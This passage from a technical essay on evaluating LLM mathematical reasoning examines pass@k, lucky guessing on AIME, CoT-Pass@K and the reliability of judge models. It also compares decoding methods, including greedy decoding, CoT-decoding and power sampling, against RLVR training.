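They also tested how quickly rankings settle. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of contest problems and took the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as the correct one. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT contest (HMMT), ranking by average accuracy matched it consistently after about 44 runs, while pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8 took about 70. On the two AIME exams, pass@k often failed to match it even after 80 runs.

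These results show that pass@k is a poor way to estimate a ranking by average accuracy, but that is only a partial argument against it. In the coin simulation, all the measures eventually gave the same ranking, so the ones that took longer to reach it were only noisier. Two real models can rank differently by pass@k and by average accuracy even when both measures are known exactly, and people who care about rare successes have no reason to treat the ranking by average accuracy as the correct one.

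When samples are few, the uniform prior pulls accuracy estimates strongly toward 50%. A model that answers all 30 problems correctly in a single run gets a posterior mean of 2/3 on each, so its estimated accuracy is 67%. This happens because giving each problem its own uniform prior amounts to assuming, before any test, that the model's average accuracy is close to 50%, with a standard deviation of only 5.3 points. The prior doesn't change the ranking, but the estimates and intervals can be badly off for a very strong or very weak model.

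Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* by learning the prior from the benchmark. If a model fails most problems on every attempt, they take this as evidence that its success probability is low on the other problems too. They use this pooled information to predict pass@k from few samples. One version of the prior allows for a group of problems that the model never solves. This version was especially informative when many success rates were near zero.

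Hariri and colleagues' intervals also treat the set of problems as fixed. With 80 runs on AIME 2024, the error from sampling answers would be about half a point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the error from the choice of 30 problems would still be about 6.7 points. A narrow interval therefore describes how well the model does on that exam, and anyone who takes it as a measure of mathematical ability will be far too confident.

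### What a success rate leaves out

Two models can have the same pass@1 even though their successes are distributed very differently across problems. People who hold that only success rates exist can answer that their view gives each problem its own rate, and that averaging those rates hides the difference.

However, a model's success rate on a single problem is much harder to measure than its average across problems. With 64 samples of a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points. Low rates are even harder to measure, since ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 failures in a row. The difference between 0.1% and practically zero can matter for RLVR, which needs at least one correct sample to learn from. So this view still leaves open whether a model can solve a problem at all, because ordinary tests can't determine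 whether the success rate p is practically zero.

There is also some doubt about what the rate describes. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by up to 15 points, and varying the top-p threshold changed it by up to 8. Some of this was seed noise, but a success rate belongs to a combination of model, decoder, prompt and grader. A supporter can reply that a car's fuel consumption also depends on speed and road conditions, and is still a useful fact about the car if the tester states those conditions. But this means that one model has many success rates on the same problem, none of which describes the model alone.

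Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token, so they do not tie its abilities to one decoder. They treat the prompt, temperature and method of choosing tokens as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert is inspecting a vase. Poor light can make the expert miss a forgery without removing the expertise. On their account, different prompts and decoders can reveal or hide an ability that stays the same.

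They keep a yes-or-no notion of ability and define it with a conditional. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The "whenever" clause plays the role of trying in theories of human ability, but it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. To detect such cases, they propose changing the question in ways that should affect the answer and ways that should not. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Evaluators would discard the outputs that fail this test and then check whether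 the model succeeds reliably on the rest.

The test may also expose a memorized answer, which repeatedly sampling one fixed question cannot do. Supporters of success rates can likewise address this by measuring the rate over many variants of a problem, but they then need to decide which variants count as the same task.

In other respects, the account depends on the measurements it was meant to go beyond. "Reliably" needs a threshold, and Harding and Sharadin say the threshold varies with the capability. For producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. The account also discards outputs that aren't directed at the task, so a model could go off topic in most of its runs and still count as able, although they advise caution when few outputs remain.

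The account is also vulnerable to noise because it requires only one favorable set of conditions. Suppose an evaluator tries 11 temperatures on AIME 2024, with ten runs at each, and temperature makes no real difference. With the 1.5-point standard error calculated above, the best of the 11 averages would be about 2.4 points too high. The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the temperature from one group of runs and reporting the results of new runs at that temperature. No similar correction can confirm that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might have worked.

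On Harding and Sharadin's account, we can't say whether the model has the ability to solve problems like A, where it succeeds 5% of the time, until someone has searched for better conditions. If a different prompt raised the rate to 90%, they could say that the model had the ability all along and that the first prompt had hidden it. Someone who believes only in success rates would report 5% with one prompt and 90% with the other. Both would predict the same results from further tests with those prompts, but they would disagree about whether the 5% was a poor measurement of the model's ability or an accurate measurement of its behavior with the first prompt.

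## Are the rare correct answers reasoned or guessed?

If a model answers a problem correctly in 5 of 1,000 samples, its 0.5% success rate doesn't show how it got those five answers. It may have worked the problem out, made mistakes that happened to cancel, recalled the answer from its training data, or guessed. The correct answers prove that the model can reason out the problem only if it worked out at least one of them.

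### How far guessing alone gets

If a problem has m possible answers and every sample picks one at random, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Possible answers | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% | practically 100% |
| 196 | 48% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that printed random numbers in that range, without reading the questions, would get about 19 of 30 AIME problems right at least once with 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues, who drew 1,024 samples per AIME problem, list 23 of the 30 problems from 2024 as solvable for the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The random program would reach 23 or more about one time in ten, so a high pass@1,024 on AIME is very weak evidence of reasoning until someone looks at the responses. The model was not necessarily guessing,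 though, because real models often repeat the same few wrong answers hundreds of times, which leaves fewer samples for lucky hits.

A model can also guess better than the random program, because the question often limits the possible answers. In one AIME 2024 problem, 195 of a town's 900 residents own a diamond ring, and the solver must find how many own a ring and three other things. The answer can't be more than 195, which leaves 196 candidates, and the table shows how much this raises the chance of a lucky guess. To find problems that invite guessing, Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME 2024 questions without written reasoning. They classed a problem as guessable if the model was right occasionally, for example in less than 5% of its attempts. This filter removed 12 of the 30 problems.

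*Beyond Pass@k* gives a more extreme case from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on a set of probability questions with 8,192 samples per question. The correct answers in this set take only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples, random guessing among even 1,000 possible answers would almost certainly find the correct one, so the perfect score isn't evidence of reasoning.

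The model did much worse once the paper required a minimum success rate for a problem to count as solved. The share of problems it solved fell quickly as this threshold rose to 20%, well above the 3.3% success rate of a random guess among 30 values. On a second set of problems, designed to differ from the training problems, the model looked strong at thresholds below 1%, but the share it solved had dropped sharply by a threshold of 2.5%.

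*Beyond Pass@k* attributes the perfect score to chance. That is plausible, but the drop shows only that the success rates were low. A model that solved each problem by correct reasoning in 2% of its samples would also have a perfect pass@8,192 and fail at a threshold of 2.5%. Telling rare reasoning from guessing requires reading what the model wrote.

### Reading the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues checked the problems on which guessing was the most likely explanation for a correct answer, those that a model solved in some samples but fewer than 5%. For each problem, they read every chain of thought that ended in the right answer to see whether at least one was valid.

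| Benchmark and model | Rarely solved problems | With at least one valid chain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base model | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K, after RLVR | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, base model | 7 | 5 (1 unclear) |
| AIME 2024, after RLVR | 6 | 4 |

The GSM8K result is fairly strong. With only 25 problems, a 95% confidence interval for the base model's share still runs from 80% to nearly 100%. But GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the dispute is mostly about hard ones. For AIME, Yue and colleagues leave out the unclear case and report 5 of 6, which gives an interval from 36% to nearly 100%. That range is compatible with valid reasoning on anywhere from fewer than half to almost all of the rarely solved AIME problems.

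The AIME check also covered only the 18 problems left after the guessable ones were removed, which made it a fairer test of whether the model could reason through hard problems. But it provides no evidence about the other 12, which still count toward a pass@1,024 score on the full contest.

An earlier check by Brown and colleagues estimated how often a right answer comes with valid reasoning, whereas Yue and colleagues' check requires only one valid chain per problem. Brown and colleagues took GSM8K problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had solved and graded three chains per problem that reached the right answer, 105 in all. Of these, 96 were valid. On the hardest problems, where at most 10% of samples were right, 11 of 15 chains were valid and one was not. The other three were for a problem with an incorrect answer key, so they got credit for matching a wrong answer.

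Both checks suggest that on easy word problems, even rare right answers usually come from reasoning. However, a success rate just under 10% still yields hundreds of right answers in 10,000 samples, so the check by Brown and colleagues is weak evidence about answers that appear once in 1,000.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a valid chain. Yue and colleagues print two responses from Qwen2.5-7B as examples of correct reasoning on the hardest AIME 2024 questions, picked by hand from 2,048 samples. One of them, on the diamond-ring problem, sets up the right equation after two failed attempts. It then adds four ownership figures and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Because both numbers are too low by 100, the difference between them is correct, and so is the final answer of 73. A lenient reader would say that the model understood the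 problem and was careless with arithmetic, while a strict reader would say that it reached the right answer through two errors.

### Counting only answers with approved reasoning

Hundreds of thousands of responses are too many to read by hand, so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to judge the reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if its final answer is right and the judge model approves its chain of thought. They calculate it with the usual pass@k estimator, replacing the number of right answers with the number of right answers that have approved reasoning.

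The problem they wanted to fix is real. They show four AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, answered correctly by bad routes:

- One response assumes that a rhombus must be a square.
- Another counts pairs of lines in a 12-sided figure as if every pair belonged to a rectangle, gets 630, halves it and arrives at the correct 315.
- A third adds up colorings of an octagon in five cases. Its counts are 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46, while the true counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115.
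- A fourth gives the answer "after calculating the values" without doing the calculation.

When people draw a thousand samples and look only at those with the right answer, they should expect to find some with errors that cancel this neatly. Memorization could also explain these samples, because the 2024 contest took place before Qwen2.5 was released, and a model can give a memorized answer after any reasoning, good or bad. Wen and colleagues therefore put more weight on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended.

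Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, on five benchmarks with K up to 1,024. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought three times. They scored the chains under three separate rules, which required at least one favorable verdict, a majority, or all three.

Under plain pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model as K grew and could overtake it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the results depended on the benchmark:

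| Benchmark | CoT-Pass@K result |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | The trained model leads at every K |
| AIME 2025 | The trained model leads at every K, by a wider margin |
| MATH-500 and AMC23 (an easier contest) | Little difference, since the base model soon finds an approved solution |
| Minerva (many physics problems and free-form answers) | No improvement from training |

On the two AIME contests, the base model solved some problems only with chains that the judge rejected. This seems to conflict with the hand checks, which found valid chains for most of the rarely solved problems. But the models differed in size, and the standards probably did too. The judge was instructed to look for calculation errors and missing steps as well as bad logic, and to approve only error-free reasoning. A judge that followed these instructions would have to reject the diamond-ring solution that Yue and colleagues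 present as correct.

### Mistakes by the judge

Like pass@K, which it was meant to replace, CoT-Pass@K can give credit for lucky guesses when K is large. Suppose a model can't reason its way through a problem but hits the right answer by luck in 0.5% of samples. Its pass@1,024 on that problem is 99.4%. If the judge wrongly approves 10% of the lucky chains, the problem still has a 40% chance of counting as solved with valid reasoning. If the judge approves half of them, the chance is 92%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge would have to approve fewer than 1 in 100.

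Wen and colleagues argue that judging each chain several times limits such errors. If a judge wrongly approves a faulty chain with probability f, three independent verdicts are all wrong with probability f³, which is 2.7% when f is 30%. But the verdicts come from one model reading the same text, so they may not be independent.

They also checked difficult cases by hand and report that at least one of the three rules was right in each case. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the check could fail only if all three rules agreed on the wrong verdict. Whenever they disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the chain and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be right.

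Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by deliberately damaging solutions. They made four altered copies of each of 720 solutions with correct answers, which two small Qwen3.5 models had written for problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. The table shows how often the original judge and two larger ones approved each version under the majority rule.

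| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges reacted measurably to a changed number in the middle of a solution. The two larger judges often rejected a wrong final answer, but less often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. Apparently they mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge approved most of the wrong answers in both cases. Its strictest rule doesn't help, since that rule accepted 42% of the solutions with a changed number and only 36% of the unaltered ones.

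CoT-Pass@K never gives credit to a wrong final answer, so the last two rows show how the judges work but not an error in the score. The changed numbers are more relevant to the score, but they are also a harsh test. The typical solution ran to 12,000 tokens or more on four of the five benchmarks, and the steps after the altered number still followed from the original one. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand how much each change damaged the argument, and a careful human might treat many of the changes as typing errors. The audit shows that the judges miss small slips, but not whether they would miss the assumption that a rhombus is a square.

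Some evidence suggests that the judges do detect larger faults. Taşaltı and colleagues also partly repeated the original experiment, with 64 samples per problem on four sets of contest problems. The judge Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the correctly answered samples from Qwen2.5 models, but 95% of those from newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For the Qwen2.5 models, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 2.7 points with one sample and 19.7 points with 64. With three other judges, including the original one, the 64-sample gap was between 19.9 and 21.5 points. For the newer models, the gap grew only from 2.0 to 4.1 points.

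The growth from 2.7 to 19.7 points means that many of the extra problems the Qwen2.5 models solved through repeated sampling had no solution that the judge approved. On a Turkish olympiad, two of these models had a pass@64 of 59.4%, but their CoT-Pass@64 was lower by 43.8 points for one and 46.9 for the other. About three quarters of the problems counted as solved therefore had a right answer but no reasoning that the judge accepted. For a newer model with the same pass@64, CoT-Pass@64 was 18.8 points lower.

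These results support Wen and colleagues' suspicion about Qwen2.5, the model family used in much of the research on RLVR. They don't replicate the comparison between a base model and its trained version, because Taşaltı and colleagues didn't test DAPO-Qwen-32B. The newer models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

The judge's errors could bias that comparison in either direction. False approvals favor whichever model produces more faulty chains with right answers. If that is the base model, as Wen and colleagues believe, these errors would make the trained model's lead look too small. False rejections could create a spurious lead, for instance if the judge rejected the base model's shorter solutions for skipping steps. A judge can also fail to approve a solution because it runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict. On the competition problems, this happened in 33–54% of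 Gemma 4's judgments of solutions by Qwen3.5 models in their long-reasoning mode, and it could account for up to 93% of the gap measured with Gemma 4 on those problems.

A stronger judge may not fix this. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5.5 to grade math responses against a reference answer. One of the paper's authors checked nine cases in which the response had no marked final answer. In eight of them, gpt-5.5 had given credit for reasoning that stopped before reaching any answer. Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and grading against a reference is a different task from checking a proof, but here too the judge was lenient toward plausible text.

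### Programs and formal proofs

Lucky answers are a problem in mathematics because the final answer is short enough to guess. They are less of a problem in programming, where a program has to produce the right output on every test. If a task has yes-or-no outputs and 20 test inputs with unrelated answers, random outputs pass every test about once in a million attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is about 0.1%. This is why Yue and colleagues trust pass@k on programming tasks.

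Brown and colleagues' Pythia results fit this explanation. None of the Pythia models solved anything on CodeContests, yet Pythia-160M reached the right answer on more than half of the MATH problems, many of which have small whole numbers as answers. The comparison isn't clean, because Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. But it is hard to believe that a model that small could solve half of a set of competition problems by reasoning.

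Incomplete tests accept some programs that are only nearly right, and these false positives become more likely as k grows, just as lucky guesses do. Suppose a model never writes a correct program for some task, but 0.5% of its programs pass the tests anyway. Its pass@1,024 is then 99.4%. Reading one of the accepted programs, or running it on more inputs, would reveal the mistake.

Luck can also come from the tests. Two of the SWE-bench Lite issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. Brown and colleagues found that some generated programs for these issues passed on some runs and failed on others because they didn't sort the items. On CodeContests, some tasks allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, so even a correct program passes only if it happens to produce that one.

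Formal proofs leave the least room for guessing. In MiniF2F-MATH, the statement to be proved generally includes the numerical answer, so the model gets no credit for producing it. The proof checker also rejects a wrong step even if a later one would cancel it. The remaining risk is that translating the problem into a formal statement makes it easier, in which case a valid proof may show less than it seems to.

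### One valid chain in 2,000 samples

If a careful reader finds exactly one valid chain of thought in 2,048 samples for a problem, the success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001% to 0.27%.

A valid chain of thought also doesn't prove that its reasoning produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut chains of thought short and measured whether this changed the probabilities of the model's possible answers. On some tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, it made almost no difference, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. A model may therefore give a sound explanation for an answer it reached in some other way, and a faulty explanation doesn't prove that it guessed. The finding is less likely to apply to hard contest problems,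 which models can rarely solve without writing out the steps.

Even when the written steps do produce the answer, the model may have got each step right by luck. If a solution has six steps and a model picks the right continuation 30% of the time at each, about 0.07% of its samples will be valid from beginning to end, or one or two in 2,048. Every line of those samples is correct, but the model was more likely to get each one wrong than right. A second model that finds the right approach in only 0.1% of samples, but then carries it through 73% of the time, would also succeed in about 0.07% of samples. Most people would credit the second model with much more understanding of the problem, since mathematicians too may try many approaches before one works.

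Neither pass@k nor CoT-Pass@K can distinguish these models, even with a perfect judge, but restarting the successful chain from different points could. If each model is given the chain's first step and continues freely, the first model will still fail more than 99% of the time, while the second will now usually succeed.

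## Is a wrong greedy answer the fault of the decoding?

When a model reasons its way to the right answer in some samples but gets a wrong answer by greedy decoding, there are two possible explanations. The model may usually fail on this problem, and the greedy run is one more failure. Or greedy decoding may cause the error, because always taking the most probable next token leads away from good reasoning that the model would otherwise produce. In that case, a better way of choosing tokens should produce the right answer without further training.

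Several research groups have built decoders for this purpose. A decoder's success is evidence about the model only if it gets no outside information about the answer. Someone who tries 50 settings on a problem and keeps the one that gives the right answer has used the answer key to solve it. Applying the same rule to every problem, without using the key, gives much better evidence.

### Probable tokens and probable responses

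*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calls greedy decoding myopic because it can miss the most probable response. To see whether a lower temperature would help, suppose a response begins with token A (60%) or token B (40%). A leads to six responses with a probability of 10% each, and B leads to a single response with a probability of 40%.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises A's share to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. To favor the most probable complete response, a decoder would have to square the probabilities of complete responses instead. The six responses that start with A would then weigh 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, and the one that starts with B would weigh 0.16, so B's share would be 73%.

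| Decoding method | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Squared probabilities of complete responses | 27% | 73% |
| Fourth power of the same probabilities | 2% | 98% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two kinds of sharpening differ in general, and describe the belief that they are the same as a common misconception. Let α be the exponent, so that the matching temperature is 1/α. Before rescaling, the weight of a possible next token is

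low temperature: (Σ p(x))^α

sharpening of complete responses: Σ p(x)^α

where both sums run over every complete response x that begins with the text so far and that token. A low temperature favors tokens that have many continuations of modest probability. Sharpening complete responses favors tokens that lead to a few very probable ones. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where one attractive token can commit the model to a line of argument with no good continuation.

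Sharpening could also do harm. If the six responses that start with A all reach the right answer in different words, ordinary sampling gives that answer 60% of the time, and taking the fourth power of each response's probability reduces this to 2%. Majority voting counts all wordings of an answer together, whereas sharpening favors an answer that has one very probable wording.

The most probable response is also not a typical one. Aboulalaâ's analogy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 tries. Aboulalaâ argues that in open-ended writing, the most probable text is also undesirable, because it tends to be flat and repetitive.

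### The effects of temperature

At a temperature of 1, a decoder occasionally picks very unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ's figure, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and all later tokens will be conditioned on it.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, measured accuracy both at a temperature of 1 and at about 0.25:

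| Model | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% → 62.3% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5% → 77.3% | 47.6% → 73.7% | 3.2% → 6.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 55.5% → 66.4% | 39.9% → 65.5% | 3.5% → 6.8% |

Decoding therefore caused many of the failures at temperature 1, but the effect depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 29% at both temperatures.

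This explanation doesn't extend to greedy decoding, which never picks an unlikely token when a likelier one is available. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, between greedy decoding and sampling at a moderate temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. On MATH-500, the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other for all three base models, and neither was consistently ahead. In four comparisons on AIME, greedy decoding matched the average sample or beat it by at most 6.7 points, which is two problems out of 30. These averages give no sign that greedy decoding understates the ability a typical sample shows. It may still do so on particular problems, such as problem B, where the right answer is the most frequent one but the greedy run misses it.

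The best temperature depends on the number of samples. Chen and colleagues found that it rose with k for their Codex models. Suppose a model at a low temperature solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others, while at a high temperature it solves the first half 60% of the time and the others 2% of the time. The low temperature gives a better pass@1 (45% against 31%), but the high one gives a better pass@100 (93% against 50%). Even with many samples, the temperature can be too high. When Zhang and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a model trained with RLVR, its pass@256 was highest at 0.6.

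Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against deterministic decoding in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over responses, and that reducing it to one response hides the model's alternative lines of reasoning. They report that self-consistency becomes much less accurate when every run is deterministic, and that some abilities that appear suddenly in larger models under sampling do not show up at all in greedy scores.

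A majority vote over forty identical greedy runs can't change the answer. If larger models raise the chance that a sampled answer is right from 1% to 30%, but greedy decoding still gives a wrong answer, the greedy score stays at zero and doesn't reflect the improvement. Greedy decoding isn't necessarily the cause of the failures, though, since 70% of the larger models' samples fail too.

Joshi and colleagues direct their argument at Thinking Machines Lab's work on repeatable outputs. But software that makes outputs repeatable doesn't require greedy decoding. An experimenter can use 100 random seeds to draw 100 different samples and reproduce each one later.

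### Branching at the first token

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) contains the clearest cases of greedy decoding hiding an ability. Wang and Zhou gave models a question followed by "A:", with no request for reasoning. Greedy decoding usually produced an answer immediately. One question was how much 16 glasses cost at $5 each when every second glass costs only 60% of the price. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, answered $60. But when its response began with its tenth most likely first token, the model worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

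Their method, CoT-decoding, finds such responses in three steps. The decoder first takes the ten most probable opening tokens instead of only the first. It then continues greedily from each, which produces ten responses. Finally, it chooses the response with the most confident answer. For each token of the answer, confidence is the probability of the model's first choice minus that of its second choice, and the method averages this difference over the whole answer:

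Δ = (1/n) · Σ (p₁ − p₂)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. In the example, the greedy $60 had a confidence of 0.029, while the worked-out $64 had 0.994. A majority vote would have failed, because most of the ten responses said 60.

Ten ordinary samples are a poor substitute for the ten branches. If the useful opening token has a probability of 0.5%, ten samples have only a 5% chance of including it, whereas CoT-decoding always tries it as long as it ranks in the top ten. The GSM8K results show the difference:

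| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over 10 samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| CoT-decoding, 10 branches | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One response, with a prompt asking for reasoning | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote over 10 samples, same prompt | 39.4% | 85.3% |

CoT-decoding raised the pretrained PaLM-2 Large's score almost to the 67.8% that the instruction-tuned version got with greedy decoding. But asking the pretrained model for its reasoning worked better than CoT-decoding and needed one response instead of ten.

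Greedy decoding went wrong here because the models assigned a higher probability to a short, direct answer than to a worked solution, not because it missed the most probable response. Searching harder for probable text made the problem worse. Wang and Zhou also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step and so usually finds a more probable complete response than greedy decoding. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 9.9% to 6.7%. On 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large got 44% right with greedy decoding, 37% with the answer from the most probable of the ten branches, and 72% with the highest-confidence answer.

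The confidence score is probably just as high after a mistaken calculation as after a correct one. Once a response contains "80 − 16 = 64", the model will be confident of 64 as its final answer because it only has to copy the number. High confidence therefore mainly identifies responses that include some working. When Wang and Zhou read the most confident responses to 100 GSM8K questions, 88% contained a chain of thought. Selecting such responses was enough to improve accuracy because these models were often right when they showed their working.

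CoT-decoding helped less as problems grew longer. On a task of tracking a coin through possible flips, it raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two rounds, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is close to guessing. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were hard to find when a solution needed three or more steps. They concluded that on such tasks, worked examples in a prompt teach the model a procedure rather than only bring out one it already had.

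These results are for old models. Current ones usually write out their reasoning anyway, so making them do so would help less. The experiment still shows that a wrong greedy answer can come from how a response begins, even when the model can do the arithmetic.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du wanted to see whether sharpening the probabilities of complete responses, as in the example with A and B, could replace training. Researchers who doubt that RLVR teaches new reasoning often describe it as making probable responses more probable. If that is all it does, a decoder that does the same to the base model should perform about as well.

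The target is the power distribution, which gives each response x a probability proportional to its weight, p(x)^α. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Computing these probabilities directly is infeasible because it would require adding up the weights of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two weights.

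Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)]}

Here q is the probability that the rewriting procedure would produce a given version from the same starting position. If q is the same for both versions and the new one is half as probable as the old one, the sampler accepts it one time in 16. The sampler makes ten such attempts, adds the next block and repeats. It has no access to the right answer. With enough attempts, its output would follow the power distribution.

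The table shows accuracy based on one final response per problem. The last column shows the models' accuracy after Karan and Du trained them with GRPO on MATH problems.

| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
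| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and can beat it on other tasks. On MATH-500, power sampling closes about 87% of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 1 and the version trained with GRPO. But most of that improvement comes from lowering the temperature to 0.25, and power sampling closes only 61% of the gap that remains. Its wins over GRPO on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are also less impressive than they look, because the GRPO training used only mathematics problems. For the Phi model, that training barely helped even on mathematics and made programming worse.

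When Karan and Du drew several samples for each MATH-500 problem, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k. Power sampling therefore improved single-response accuracy without reducing coverage.

The method generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, where T is the number of tokens in the response, B is the number of tokens in each block and N is the number of attempts the sampler makes per block. For Karan and Du's average response of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. At the same block size, a response of 6,000 tokens would need 78 times as many.

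Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that power sampling needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks ahead at possible continuations during generation instead of going back to revise. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.8% on MATH-500 and 75.6% on HumanEval, against 70.6% and 62.2% for the original sampler. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip blocks where the model is never very uncertain about the next token. They report speeds up to 12.6 times as fast and the best or tied-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons.

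Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's sampler starts rewriting at positions where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises, rather than at random ones. If a model chooses its proof strategy in the first 20 tokens of a 2,000-token solution, a random position has only a 1% chance of being early enough to change that choice. On MATH-500, 16 rewrites from a position where uncertainty rose gave about ten different final answers on average, compared with between seven and eight from positions where it didn't. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2026 was 10.3% with their sampler, 9.5% with random positions and 6.4% with a low temperature.

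Researchers disagree about whether power sampling beats best-of-N, which draws several responses and keeps the most probable one. Zhou and colleagues compared the two using about the same number of generated tokens, and their sampler did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found that best-of-N recovers most of power sampling's gains. They also cite work from the same year in which Yang, Sun and Ma showed that this kind of sharpening can make a majority vote less accurate.

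### Comparing decoding with training on the same model

Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations side by side. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, then changed how the untrained base model generated its responses and measured how much of the improvement from training each change reproduced. Their main test set was the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Training had raised the average success rate on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

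For power sampling, they also used two other base models and their trained versions:

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
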